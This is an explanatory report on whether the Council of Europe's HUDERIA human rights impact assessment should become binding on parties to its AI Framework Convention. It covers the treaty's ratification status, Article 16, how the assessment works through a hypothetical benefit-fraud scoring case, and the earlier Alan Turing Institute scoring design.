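# Should the Council of Europe's HUDERIA Impact Assessment Be Binding on Parties to the AI Convention?

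## The AI treaty, the HUDERIA guidance and what "binding" could mean

HUDERIA, short for "human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment", is a method for working out how an AI system may affect those three things. The Council of Europe, which publishes it, is an international organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, though its members include all 27 EU countries as well as others such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies.

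In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the Framework Convention). Article 16 requires states that join to ensure that the risks of AI systems are assessed and managed. They do not have to use HUDERIA to do this, and the dispute is over whether they should have to.

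### How a state joins the treaty, and who has joined

A framework convention sets out general principles and duties and leaves each state to choose the laws and administrative measures to carry them out. More detailed rules can follow in separate agreements. The drafters recognised the AI Convention's "framework character" in its preamble and added that further instruments on specific issues may supplement it (Council of Europe, 2024).

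The general wording also had to suit a wide range of governments. According to the Council of Europe's page on the treaty, the 46 member states drafted it with the EU, observer states including the United States, Canada and Japan, and other non-members such as Australia, Israel and Uruguay. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry also took part.

A government joins the treaty in two steps. It first signs, becoming a signatory, which signals that it intends to join but does not yet oblige it to carry out the treaty. To become a party, it must then ratify the treaty, usually after its parliament agrees, and deposit the document of ratification with the Council of Europe's Secretary General. Parties have no duties under the treaty until it is in force. This requires five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, to ratify it. The treaty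 then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

The convention is still well short of that threshold. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Ten of the 21 signed on the day the convention opened for signature, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Albania signed most recently, on 15 June 2026. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe member states, and the other six are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

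The EU counts towards the five ratifications required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because it is not a member state. Four more signatories therefore have to ratify, including at least three member states. No EU country has signed in its own name, so on the present list of signatories the three would have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Ukraine. Switzerland's path to ratification was still a topic for discussion at a conference in Zurich at the treaty's second anniversary in September 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

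As of early December 2026, no party has any obligations under the treaty yet, including the EU, which the Council of Europe already calls the "first Party". The Council of Europe's news pages, which announced both the EU's ratification and Albania's signature, reported no further ratification up to late November 2026. Even if one was missed, the treaty would still need three more. If four suitable ratifications arrived before the end of December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

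Some websites misreport the treaty's status. According to an August 2025 update at the top of Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the treaty had passed the ratification threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025, with the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed it, and France appears among the signatories only through the EU.

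### Where HUDERIA came from

HUDERIA is older than the treaty. In 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. The Committee of Ministers is the Council of Europe's decision-making body, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies. Government representatives from all the member states (47 until Russia's membership ended in 2022) sat on CAHAI with observer states, other international organisations, companies and civil society groups, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page.

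CAHAI's policy development group, one of its three working groups, asked the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, to turn an outline of an impact assessment into a full proposal. The institute released its design, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI systems*, in February 2022. By then CAHAI had finished its work. It had adopted its final paper at a meeting that ended on 2 December 2021 and sent it to the Committee of Ministers.

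That paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), is the best evidence of what legal status the assessment's first sponsors had in mind. CAHAI recommended a binding treaty that would cover all sectors and provide for a way of classifying AI systems by risk, with an initial review of each system to decide whether it needed a full HUDERIA. It distinguished impact assessment in general, which it called "an element of the overall legal framework" it proposed, from the specific HUDERIA model, which "need not necessarily form a constituent part" of a binding instrument. In a later section on possible additional instruments, CAHAI called it both useful and necessary to supplement the treaty with a "non-legally binding model".

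CAHAI did not argue this choice at length, but two remarks elsewhere in the paper suggest its reasons. It thought an international treaty should establish basic principles and norms and avoid detailed technical parameters. It also warned that requiring assessments that diverge from existing supervision under national law would be "unjustifiably costly and burdensome". CAHAI had not proposed a binding HUDERIA model, whatever governments later conceded in the treaty negotiations.

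### Adoption, and what is still missing

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) succeeded CAHAI in 2022. It negotiated the treaty and took over HUDERIA. By July 2024, when a pilot programme was under way, the work was divided into a methodology and a model. Slides from the Council of Europe (2024) say the methodology would serve as guidance for the parties, and describe the model as a "non-legally binding concrete model" to help people apply the methodology.

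The finished documents keep this division. The HUDERIA Methodology gives general guidance and describes the four elements of an assessment. The HUDERIA Model is a growing set of accompanying lists and tools. Its first published part supports context-based risk analysis (COBRA), the first of the four elements. In this step, the assessor identifies risk factors and decides how much further assessment a system needs.

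| Part of HUDERIA | Adopted by the expert committee | Committee of Ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology | CAI, 28 November 2024 | Approved 26 February 2025 |
| Model: COBRA resources | CAI, 5 November 2025 | Approved 25 February 2026 (formally, "took note") |
| Model: stakeholder engagement; roles and responsibilities | CDNET, 21–23 October 2026 | No decision announced by late November 2026 |

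Council of Europe sources differ on the wording in the second row. Its *HUDERIA* page states that the Committee of Ministers approved the COBRA resources, but in the formal decision, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), the ministers' deputies only "took note of" them. The difference has no practical effect because the guidance has no legal force, but the decision is weaker evidence of political commitment than the announcement suggests.

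The Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), in the third row, took over from the CAI on 1 January 2026. It also looks after the treaty until the Conference of the Parties is set up. The Conference will be made up of party representatives and will follow up the treaty's implementation. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), CDNET is to complete the remaining components of the Model by 31 December 2026, again as non-binding guidance. The two components it adopted in October 2026 cover how to involve affected people and how to divide responsibilities among those who build and use a system.

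The Council of Europe has announced no supporting material for the other two elements of the Methodology, the detailed risk and impact assessment and the mitigation plan. Its *Meetings of the CDNET* calendar lists the next plenary for April 2027, so anything still outstanding will probably miss the deadline. The COBRA resources also lack a Resource D, which the CAI considered but left out for the time being, so they are lettered A, B, C, E and F. Making HUDERIA compulsory today would therefore commit states to an incomplete set of documents.

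For now, the Council of Europe spreads HUDERIA through training courses. In September 2026 it worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to run a course for 30 participants from the health field, and in November it ran another for local and regional authorities from 18 European countries.

### The status HUDERIA claims for itself

In April 2026, the Council of Europe brought the Methodology and the COBRA resources together in one volume, *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). Its introduction describes HUDERIA as "stand-alone, non-legally binding guidance". Parties to the treaty may use or adapt it, in whole or in part, or build on another approach, provided that they "fully meet their obligations" under the treaty. This is a settled position, since the CAI had already written practically the same passage into the original version, the Council of Europe's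 *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

The same passage includes a less obvious disclaimer that HUDERIA is not "intended as an interpretative aid" for the treaty. Treaty language is often vague, and lawyers who disagree about what a phrase requires will look for related documents that the same governments have agreed on. Without the disclaimer, a government that objected to another party's cursory assessments could argue that "assessment" in the treaty means something like the HUDERIA process, because the same committee negotiated the treaty and adopted HUDERIA. The guidance would then gain legal weight that nobody had voted to give it. The drafters presumably added the disclaimer to prevent that argument.

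Parties must still meet the treaty's own requirements on risk management, whichever method they choose. The Council of Europe describes these requirements as a "baseline" in the HUDERIA introduction. The disclaimer also does not stop a country from making HUDERIA compulsory at home. A government can pass a law or issue an instruction requiring its ministries to follow the Methodology step by step, and the obligation would then come from domestic law.

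### Three things that could be binding

A treaty does not usually bind a hospital or a software company directly, only the parties that join it, so a binding HUDERIA would in practice mean that each party had to make organisations on its territory carry out the assessment. How far this extended into the private sector would depend partly on the party. The Framework Convention applies to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, but for other private actors a party can choose between applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations, as has the EU, through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures.

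People who call for "mandatory HUDERIA" may also have any of three obligations in mind for the organisations. In a hypothetical case, a city wants to buy software that ranks applicants for social housing.

The least demanding rule is a *duty to assess*. The city must carry out an impact assessment before it uses the software, but it decides what the assessment covers. Even two pages on data protection that never mention discrimination might satisfy the rule. CAHAI favoured a limited duty of this kind. All systems would have an initial review, but because a full assessment takes time and money, CAHAI thought the law should generally require one only where there are "clear and objective indications" of relevant risks.

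A rule on *minimum content* adds a list of what the assessment has to cover. The city might have to consider how likely wrongful rejections are and how badly they would hurt people, consult tenants' groups, and record what it will do about the problems it finds. It could still use any procedure that meets these requirements, whether HUDERIA, a national form or a method its own staff devised. CAHAI also partly supported this kind of rule. It recommended four main steps for any full assessment: identifying risks, assessing impacts, examining who is responsible for what, and planning mitigation with continuing evaluation. For the second step it listed some fifteen matters to examine, from the system's autonomy and the quality of its data to whether the harm is reversible. It thought some of these criteria "may need to be enshrined" in the treaty so that assessors would apply them consistently.

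With a *prescribed method*, the procedure becomes law. The city would have to work through the HUDERIA elements using the official lists of risk factors, and it could be in breach even after a thorough assessment if it had followed some other process. This is the literal meaning of a binding HUDERIA, and the one CAHAI did not ask for. It would also take some redrafting, because the text currently lets users change the order of the elements or apply only certain parts of the Methodology, and a court could hardly enforce a procedure on those terms.

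## What the treaty already requires and how HUDERIA could be made binding

The treaty deals with risk assessment in a single article, Article 16 (Council of Europe, 2024). All four of its paragraphs are addressed to the parties. The table sorts their contents by how firm they are and by the three senses of "binding".

| Article 16 | What a party must do | How firm | Nearest sense of "binding" |
|---|---|---|---|
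| Paragraph 1 | Have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks | Firm | Duty to assess |
| Paragraph 2, opening words | Make the measures "graduated and differentiated" | "As appropriate" | Duty to assess, which may vary from case to case |
| 2(a) and (b) | Take due account of context, intended use, severity and probability | Firm | Minimum content |
| 2(c) | Consider the views of stakeholders, especially people whose rights may suffer | "Where appropriate" | Minimum content |
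| 2(d) to (f) | Apply the measures throughout a system's life, monitor, and document | Firm | Minimum content |
| 2(g) | Require testing before first use and after significant changes | "Where appropriate" | Minimum content |
| Paragraph 3 | "Seek to ensure" that adverse impacts are adequately addressed | Duty of effort | None (it concerns the response to harm) |
| Paragraph 4 | Assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Firm, but the party decides which uses qualify | None (it concerns the state's own policy) |

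No paragraph of Article 16 prescribes a method. It is also less clear than the first row suggests whether the article requires the city buying housing software to examine that software. Paragraph 1 obliges a party to "adopt or maintain measures", and the Council of Europe (2024) explains in the Explanatory Report, its commentary on the treaty, that these need not be laws. Circulars, non-binding guidance and internal procedures can count, including those that predate the treaty. A party may place the assessment at "regulatory level", by sorting types of system into risk classes, at "operational level", by giving the task to the organisations involved, or at both. It may limit the operational part to certain categories of system. A government could therefore put housing software in a low class and ask little of the city.

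The firm requirements in paragraph 2 make that harder to defend. A party's measures must include monitoring and a record of actual impacts, and a ministry can hardly record how the software affects applicants unless someone at the city checks. The most plausible reading is that someone must assess the systems that pose serious risks, while the state decides who does it and in what form.

Article 16 sets only limited minimum content for assessments. For instance, a party must ensure that they take "due account" of severity, but the article does not specify how deep the analysis should go. The requirements for consultation and testing are softened, and housing applicants would probably care most about these two. A government that thought it inappropriate to consult tenants' groups about a particular system could cite the text in its defence.

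### What changed during the negotiations

On 18 December 2023 the Council of Europe (2023) published the draft that went into the third and final reading. All of Article 16 was in square brackets, which usually mark text that negotiators have not yet agreed. Several of the duties in that draft article were stronger than those in the treaty.

One of them would have made Parties require, "where appropriate", that information about efforts to identify, assess and mitigate risks be made public. The treaty omits this duty, and the Explanatory Report says only that documentation "may include public reporting of adverse impacts". Under Article 14, on remedies, affected people should receive, where appropriate, relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights. A journalist or a tenants' group with no case of its own has no similar claim. The omission matters, though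 "where appropriate" would have left governments plenty of room to keep assessments private.

The clause on bans changed more. The draft would have required each party to take the measures needed "to put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses considered incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party now only has to assess whether it needs such measures. Each party also decides for itself which uses are incompatible, so a government that considers no use incompatible doesn't have to make the assessment.

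Other edits also weakened the draft. It would have required parties to "integrate" the perspective of all relevant stakeholders, but the treaty only has them "consider" it where appropriate. The duty of effort in paragraph 3 replaced a requirement to implement "sufficient preventive and mitigating measures". The duration and reversibility of harm were removed from the article and now appear only in the commentary.

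The negotiators also strengthened some provisions. They added testing after significant modifications and specified that documentation must cover actual and potential impacts. The Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), the version sent to its Parliamentary Assembly that spring, began the list in paragraph 2 with "should", which would have made every item advisory. The negotiators later removed that word, so in the adopted text the "shall" at the start of the sentence governs the whole list. The spring draft already lacked the publication duty and had the clause on bans in its present form.

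Neither draft of Article 16 named HUDERIA or any other method, so making HUDERIA binding would create a new obligation rather than restore one that governments had removed at the last minute.

### One approach or many

The Explanatory Report offers some support for a common method. Paragraph 105 describes Article 16 as prescribing risk management "by following and enabling the development of a methodology with concrete and objective criteria". According to paragraph 106, the purpose is "to ensure a uniform approach" to identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. Paragraph 124, on training, mentions "the methodology set out in Article 16", although Article 16 contains no methodology.

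But the Council of Europe then says in paragraph 106 that parties are "best placed to make relevant regulatory choices", and in paragraph 107 that they have flexibility in "the approaches and methodologies they choose". The plural nouns in paragraph 107 are hard to reconcile with a uniform approach.

The passages can be partly reconciled. Paragraph 106 applies uniformity to the analysis of risks and flexibility to the "governance and regulation" around it, which would allow common criteria under different national systems. But paragraph 107 extends the flexibility to methodologies. This leaves a weaker reading, in which each party needs a method with concrete and objective criteria, but the method can differ between countries. A detailed national form would meet that requirement, but merely telling ministries to "consider human rights" would not.

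Even this reading has limited force, because the Explanatory Report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, and HUDERIA's disclaimer means it cannot serve as one either. The passages are better evidence that the drafters hoped for convergence than that they required it.

### Systems and organisations outside the duty

The treaty covers the city and its housing software. The drafters understood "public authority" to include municipal bodies, and the duties extend to companies working for an authority under contract. For other companies, each party chooses between two options in a declaration under Article 3(1)(b), but the three declarations in the Treaty Database differ more than that choice suggests.

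Norway's declaration is a single unqualified sentence, so Article 16 would apply in full to the activities of Norwegian companies. The EU relies on its AI Act, so in practice companies there will have the assessment duties set by EU law. Ukraine said it will take other measures but did not name them. It must still address the risks from private-sector AI, but under the Explanatory Report administrative or even voluntary measures may be enough.

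In October 2026, the database showed no declaration from the other 18 signatories, which include the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Switzerland. They need not make one until they ratify, and parties may change their declarations later. Under the option Norway chose, Chapters II to VI of the treaty apply to private companies, and Article 16 is in Chapter V. If the parties wrote HUDERIA into that article, the change would apply to private companies in Norway but not automatically to those in Ukraine.

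Some activities are exempt whoever carries them out:

- **National security.** A party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. It may apply the treaty voluntarily. Ordinary police work stays covered as long as national security is not at stake, as do other uses of a system that also serves security purposes.
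- **National defence.** Defence matters are outside the treaty altogether, as they are outside the Council of Europe's remit.
- **Research and development.** Work on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the city tried its software on real applicants, it could hardly call the trial exempt research.

Under Articles 33 and 34, federal states may also limit their obligations to fit their division of powers, provided that the treaty applies to the central government. For matters that belong to their states or provinces, the federal government then only has to pass the provisions on to them with a favourable opinion. Canada, Switzerland and the United States could all use this clause, and it might well exclude a local housing office. No signatory had entered such a reservation by October 2026.

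Under Article 27(2), parties that are EU members must apply EU rules in their relations with one another, without prejudice to the treaty's purpose or to its full application with other parties. The clause has little effect at present because no EU country is joining in its own name. The Council of the European Union held in its decision to ratify, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), that only the Union should become a party.

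Under that decision, the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) had argued that the Act covers the treaty's principles and obligations "to a large extent", including those on risk and impact assessment. If HUDERIA became binding on the EU, the EU would have to amend its law or persuade the other parties that its own assessments were equivalent.

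### Who would check

Compliance is mainly a national matter. Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate one or more independent, impartial oversight bodies with the powers, expertise and resources they need. The role could go to a data protection authority, an equality body, or a unit inside a government body if it is sufficiently independent of the people whose AI use it supervises. The treaty does not entitle oversight bodies to receive every assessment or require their approval before a system is used.

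Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. The reports cover what the party has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address private-sector risks.

The Conference can discuss problems, make recommendations and help parties settle disputes amicably. The treaty gives it no power to fine a party or order a change, and creates no international procedure through which a rejected housing applicant could complain. Making HUDERIA binding would give national overseers a clearer standard to apply, but would not by itself change these limits. A government that ignored the prescribed method would face the same reporting duty and diplomatic pressure as before.

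### Routes to a binding HUDERIA

An amendment under Article 28 would bind every party, so any one of them could block it. A party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference may propose an amendment. The Committee of Ministers must approve the text, which enters into force on the thirtieth day after all the parties have accepted it. All 46 Council of Europe members sit on that committee, whether or not they have joined the treaty. A party such as Japan would have no seat but could withhold its acceptance. The drafters intended this procedure primarily for "relatively minor changes of a procedural and technical character", and replacing a free choice of method with a compulsory method would be hard to present as minor.

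The drafters had amending protocols in mind for major changes, meaning further treaties that rewrite the original. Neither the Framework Convention nor the Explanatory Report specifies how many ratifications such a protocol would need, so the protocol's final clauses would have to set the number. If every party had to ratify before the protocol took effect, each would again have a veto. If fewer ratifications were enough, two versions of Article 16 could be in force at once.

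A separate protocol would leave Article 16 as it is and add a HUDERIA obligation only for the states that ratify it. The preamble's mention of further instruments leaves room for this, and Article 23 has the parties consider "possible supplementation". Willing governments could go ahead without the reluctant ones, but different parties would then have different rules. The protocol would also need its own threshold for entry into force, and ratifications might take years, given the parent treaty's slow progress. It is also uncertain who would sign for the EU, because the Council of the European Union wants the division of powers between the EU and its member states examined afresh for any amendment or future agreement.

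The Conference could act less formally by recommending HUDERIA under Article 23(2)(c). Such a recommendation would not be legally binding, but the Explanatory Report describes it as a joint opinion that parties should take into account "in good faith". The recommendation could state, for example, that an assessment covering HUDERIA's four elements satisfies Article 16. The parties would then be agreeing to give HUDERIA some of the interpretative weight that its text disclaims. Governments could still use another method, though they might have to explain why it was as good.

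The Conference has not yet adopted the voting rules that will determine how easily a recommendation can pass. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and the EU will seek 27 votes, one for each member state. In a Conference of five parties where the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. The other parties may refuse this. The EU's fallback is for the Commission to propose that member states join alongside the Union, in which case Article 27(2) would apply to them.

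The Conference of the Parties could also build HUDERIA into the reporting format, which it decides under Article 24(2). If the format took its headings from HUDERIA, every party would have to describe how risks are identified, affected people are consulted, impacts are assessed and mitigation is planned. This would not need a new treaty, because the duty to report is already binding. Governments would have to answer the questions, but this would not oblige ministries or companies to follow the method, and a party could truthfully report that it does things differently. The answers would still be comparable, so they would show which countries have little to report.

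Of these routes, only a party's own law could impose the method directly on organisations, and only that route does not depend on the treaty being in force. Article 22 confirms that parties may give wider protection than the treaty requires. A government could instruct its own ministries to use HUDERIA, make it a condition of public contracts, or extend it to private companies by statute. EU countries have less freedom because the AI Act's rules are generally based on full harmonisation and cover both public and private users of AI. A national law that made HUDERIA compulsory for the same systems could therefore conflict with the Act.

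## How a HUDERIA assessment works and where it leaves the choice to its user

A government that made HUDERIA compulsory would have to decide what counts as following it. At present users can adapt almost every step, so two careful teams can assess the same system and reach very different conclusions about its risks.

In a hypothetical case, a city tries out an AI system that scores all 40,000 recipients of a benefit for likely fraud. During the trial year, the city wrongly suspends payment to 1,200 of them (3%). These include 900 of the 6,000 recipients who belong to a minority (15%) and 300 of the other 34,000 (0.9%). A team of caseworkers, lawyers and data specialists now has to advise the city whether to keep the system.

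### Context-based risk analysis

COBRA begins with scoping. The team uses project documents and desk research to describe the system's purpose and data, how far people intervene in its decisions, whom it may affect and who is responsible for it. For example, the team might record that a caseworker suspends payment whenever a score passes a certain level, and that an outside supplier built the model.

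The team then looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely but do not necessarily cause it. The Council of Europe provides three lists for this step (Resources A, B and C) and two for the next (Resources E and F), in which the team maps possible impacts.

| Resource | Subject | Sample entries | In the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risk factors in the setting where the system will operate | Number of people affected; disproportionate effects on vulnerable groups | Many recipients depend on the benefit |
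| B | Risk factors in design and development | Whether the data represent the people affected; whether developers measure more than overall accuracy | An overall rate of 3% hides the 15% |
| C | Risk factors in deployment | Operators' training; how directly the system shapes decisions | Caseworkers may suspend payments without checking the score |
| E | Seventeen areas of concern, with sample risks and legal provisions | Equality and non-discrimination; health and social security | Both apply |
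| F | Sectors, matched to the areas in E | Family life and social care, which includes public benefits; energy management | The first entry points to seven areas, including privacy, property and children |

Resource F's entry on public benefits does not refer to the administration of justice or the rule of law, although a recipient whose payments stop may well need to appeal. The list is only illustrative, so the team can add both areas. A government that turned the list into a compulsory checklist would have to look for such gaps first.

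For each impact, the team makes a first estimate of four variables:

- *Scale* is the seriousness of the harm.
- *Scope* is the number of people affected and how long the effects last. In COBRA it also includes their vulnerability.
- *Reversibility* is how far people can return to their earlier position, or an equivalent one.
- *Probability* is how likely the harm is.

The first three make up *severity*. Harms within one case can differ sharply in how reversible they are. The city can repay a missed payment, but if a family has lost its home in the meantime, paying the arrears will not get the home back.

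COBRA ends with triage, where the team decides how much more assessment the system needs. The team can stop if it finds that harmful impacts are unlikely or insignificant. It can also stop if it finds that the use is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, in which case the city should not go ahead. Otherwise the team continues, but the Council of Europe sets no threshold for a full assessment.

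In this step, the team also answers the "zero questions", which concern whether the benefits of building or using the system outweigh its risks. The team considers whether existing methods would work better, whether the system will meet the city's needs, and whether its effects will be equitable across groups. It also considers the quality of the data, the resources available to manage risks, and the potential for misuse. The city would struggle with the question about equity, but a bad answer does not require it to give up the system. The team can still conclude that the money recovered from fraud outweighs the harm.

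### Consultation, assessment and mitigation

The second element, stakeholder engagement, starts with the team deciding whether to do it. If the team goes ahead, it identifies the groups with most at stake and considers what its members might miss because of their backgrounds. It then sets objectives, chooses a method and consults the groups. If nobody on the team has lived on benefits, for example, it might consult a claimants' association, which could tell it about people who stopped claiming after a suspension and so disappeared from the data. When choosing a method, the team may take into account time, money and the difficulty of reaching isolated groups.

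In the third element, the risk and impact assessment, the team first works out how each harm could arise. Past fraud investigations might have concentrated on the minority, for example, and a model trained on their results could do the same. The team then examines the four variables in more depth, including any combined effects with other systems. If the city's housing office used the same fraud scores, a family wrongly flagged once could lose both its income and its place on a waiting list.

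Suppose two teams rate the scope of the wrongful suspensions. The first rates it low because the error affected 1,200 people in one city, and most had their money back within months. Resource A gives a service with about 10,000 applicants a year as an example of "moderate" size and an insurer with 1.2 million policyholders as "large", so 1,200 looks small. The team has seen the figures for the minority but notes that 85% of the minority's members had no wrongful suspension.

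The second team rates the scope high. It follows the Council of Europe's advice to give special consideration to exposure, the share of a group that a system harms. That share is 17 times as high for the minority as for other recipients, and the minority accounts for three-quarters of the errors. One of the guidance's examples of a group that may have high exposure is poor people subject to a system for allocating public benefits. The team also expects the errors to accumulate if the city keeps the system for years.

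Both teams have followed HUDERIA. Exposure is low when the system harms a "small fraction" of a group and high when it harms a "very large fraction", and 15% could count as either. Resource A refers to people "potentially affected", which could mean the 1,200 people with wrongful suspensions or all 40,000 whom the system scores. A third team that never looked at the figures by group would be harder to defend, although even the questions about exposure are optional, since a team "may" consider them.

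The difference can also affect the fourth element, the mitigation plan, because the team uses severity and probability to decide which problems to address first. The Council of Europe suggests four kinds of response, in order of preference. The city could *avoid* the harm by no longer using scores to suspend payments, or *mitigate* it by having a caseworker check each case before a suspension. For people already harmed, it could *restore* their position by repaying arrears and deleting false fraud flags, and *compensate* them for costs such as interest on debts.

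The finished plan sets out these measures and who is responsible for them. Where appropriate, it also explains how people can seek a remedy, though national and international law determine which legal remedies exist. The team should plan to repeat the assessment until the city retires the system, but it can choose the timing, so one city might check error rates by group every three months while another might wait for complaints.

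### The choices a binding text would have to settle

| Choice | What HUDERIA allows now | What a binding text would have to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Order and selection of elements | Users can change the order or apply only some parts | Which elements are compulsory and which depend on earlier results |
| Combining the variables | A formula, a matrix, rules or judgement | Levels for each variable, a way to combine them, and the weight of harm concentrated in one group |
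| Threshold for full assessment | The authority or project team chooses | A score, a list of uses or another trigger, and who may make exceptions |
| Consulting affected people | The authority or project team decides whether and how | When consultation is compulsory, with whom, and how the organisation must respond |
| Publication | Publishing findings and plans is one of several criteria that "may serve as guidance" | What to publish, by when, and the grounds for withholding it |

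The criterion on publishing an assessment's findings appears in the section on stakeholder engagement. A city that skips stakeholder engagement also skips the guidance on publishing its findings, so the people it did not consult may never learn of them.

How to combine the variables would be the hardest of the five choices to settle. Legislators can vote to make assessments public, but to write a rating scale they would have to say how much hardship makes a harm "serious" and how unequal error rates can be before the inequality outweighs a small total. The Council of Europe says little about this except that a method may consider both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many.

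It also attached a disclaimer to the COBRA resources that goes further than the one in the Methodology. Under this disclaimer, the resources are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards, and HUDERIA is "not a means for implementing the Framework Convention". A government that made the lists compulsory would give them a role their drafters expressly ruled out.

### The stricter original design

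The Alan Turing Institute's original proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), left fewer of these choices open. It was meant to help organisations comply with a future binding legal framework on AI. Under the proposal, a team fills in a long questionnaire, and software uses the answers to produce a report with recommended actions. Some answers count as moderate or major risk factors. Others are "prohibitive" and call for measures to prevent the harm before the project continues. If the city answered that its system might disproportionately affect vulnerable groups, the report would automatically list a major risk factor.

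The report also gives each possible harm a risk score:

*risk score = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood*

- Gravity runs from 1 for minor or moderate harm to 4 for catastrophic harm.
- The number of people counts for 0.5 up to 10,000, 1 up to 100,000, 1.5 up to a million and 2 above that.
- Likelihood runs from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely).

A total of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high. In a sample report, Leslie and colleagues gave discrimination a gravity of 3. Adding 1 point for the 40,000 recipients and 4 for a harm that has already happened gives the city's system a score of 8, which is very high. A more lenient team might set gravity at 2 and count only the 1,200 people with wrongful suspensions, but it would still reach 6.5, which is high. The formula would considerably narrow the disagreement between the two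 teams, though it still requires judgement.

One weakness is that the score depends on the number of people affected but not on the share of a group affected, so that part of the result would be the same if the 1,200 errors were spread evenly across all recipients. Leslie and colleagues treated the scores as provisional and planned to revisit them with affected people. They misapplied their own rule in one case. They describe as high risk a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people, but their tables give it 5.5 points, which is moderate. Such an error matters little in guidance, but in a law it could decide which duties apply.

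The score determines how much work follows. For high and very high risks, Leslie and colleagues recommended comprehensively involving affected people throughout the project. Experts and stakeholders were to confirm even a low score.

The proposal's last element was an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system meets its goals. The city might choose fairness as a goal and claim that members of the minority are no longer wrongly suspended at a higher rate. It would need new error rates for each group to support this claim, which would fail on the figures from the trial year.

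The adopted HUDERIA has no assurance case, scoring rule or grades of risk factor, and consultation is optional. In the original full assessment, Leslie and colleagues followed UN guidance that puts the severity of a human rights harm first, and left probability out or made it secondary. Under the adopted text, teams weigh severity and probability together when they set priorities, so a grave but improbable harm may rank lower. The adopted version is more thorough in one respect, because teams consider reversibility from the start, which the original left until the full assessment.

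Some of this loosening came late. In *Introducing the HUDERIA*, a set of slides from July 2024, Pak (2024), a legal adviser to the CAI, described a draft that still had a mechanism for combining scale, scope and likelihood, and called diligent stakeholder engagement "essential". By November, users might give "consideration" to using such a mechanism and to whether to consult stakeholders at all. Pak's slides may explain the general direction, though not the late changes. One of HUDERIA's goals was to leave national authorities a significant margin of discretion, since they know their own circumstances best.

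The Council of Europe does not describe Resource D, which the CAI left out, and the Methodology refers its users only to the other five resources. One guess is that Resource D was a tool for combining the variables, since none of the published resources does that. Another is that it was a review of potentially problematic uses of AI, which was one of the materials that the CAI postponed when it adopted the Methodology, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement by the Council of the Context Based Risk Analysis (COBRA) Resources* (2025).

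No supporting resources exist yet for the risk and impact assessment or the mitigation plan. A team rating reversibility therefore has a definition but no levels to choose from, although Leslie and colleagues had supplied a table of them.

### Pilots and national versions

No one appears to have published measured results from a HUDERIA pilot. The CAI's own pilot took place in June and early July 2024. Seven states volunteered and five submitted an AI system for a test run, but Pak named neither the states nor the systems and reported no findings.

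Ukraine has published more about its experience. The *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine 2024 (Stages 1 and 2)* (2024) presented participation in a Council of Europe pilot as a way to build the state's competence in assessing AI risks, and warned that such assessments can take more resources than those for data protection. In September 2024 the Ministry of Digital Transformation and the law firm Juscutum launched a series of webinars and workshops with American and British funding, according to Juscutum's *Responsible AI* (2024).

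The best account of what followed is *From Treaty to Practice*, by Leslie and Klymchuk. Each company in the Ukrainian pilot worked with a mentor with a legal background. The products were a video analytics platform, assistive technologies for people who have autism or are recovering from trauma, a career-planning tool, a fitness app, software that fills in doctors' reports, and a platform for analysing open-source intelligence. Participants asked for training in human rights and for a tool to check compliance with the EU AI Act alongside HUDERIA. They also wanted more concrete examples of how to rate severity for different groups, which is what the two teams in the invented city disagree about.

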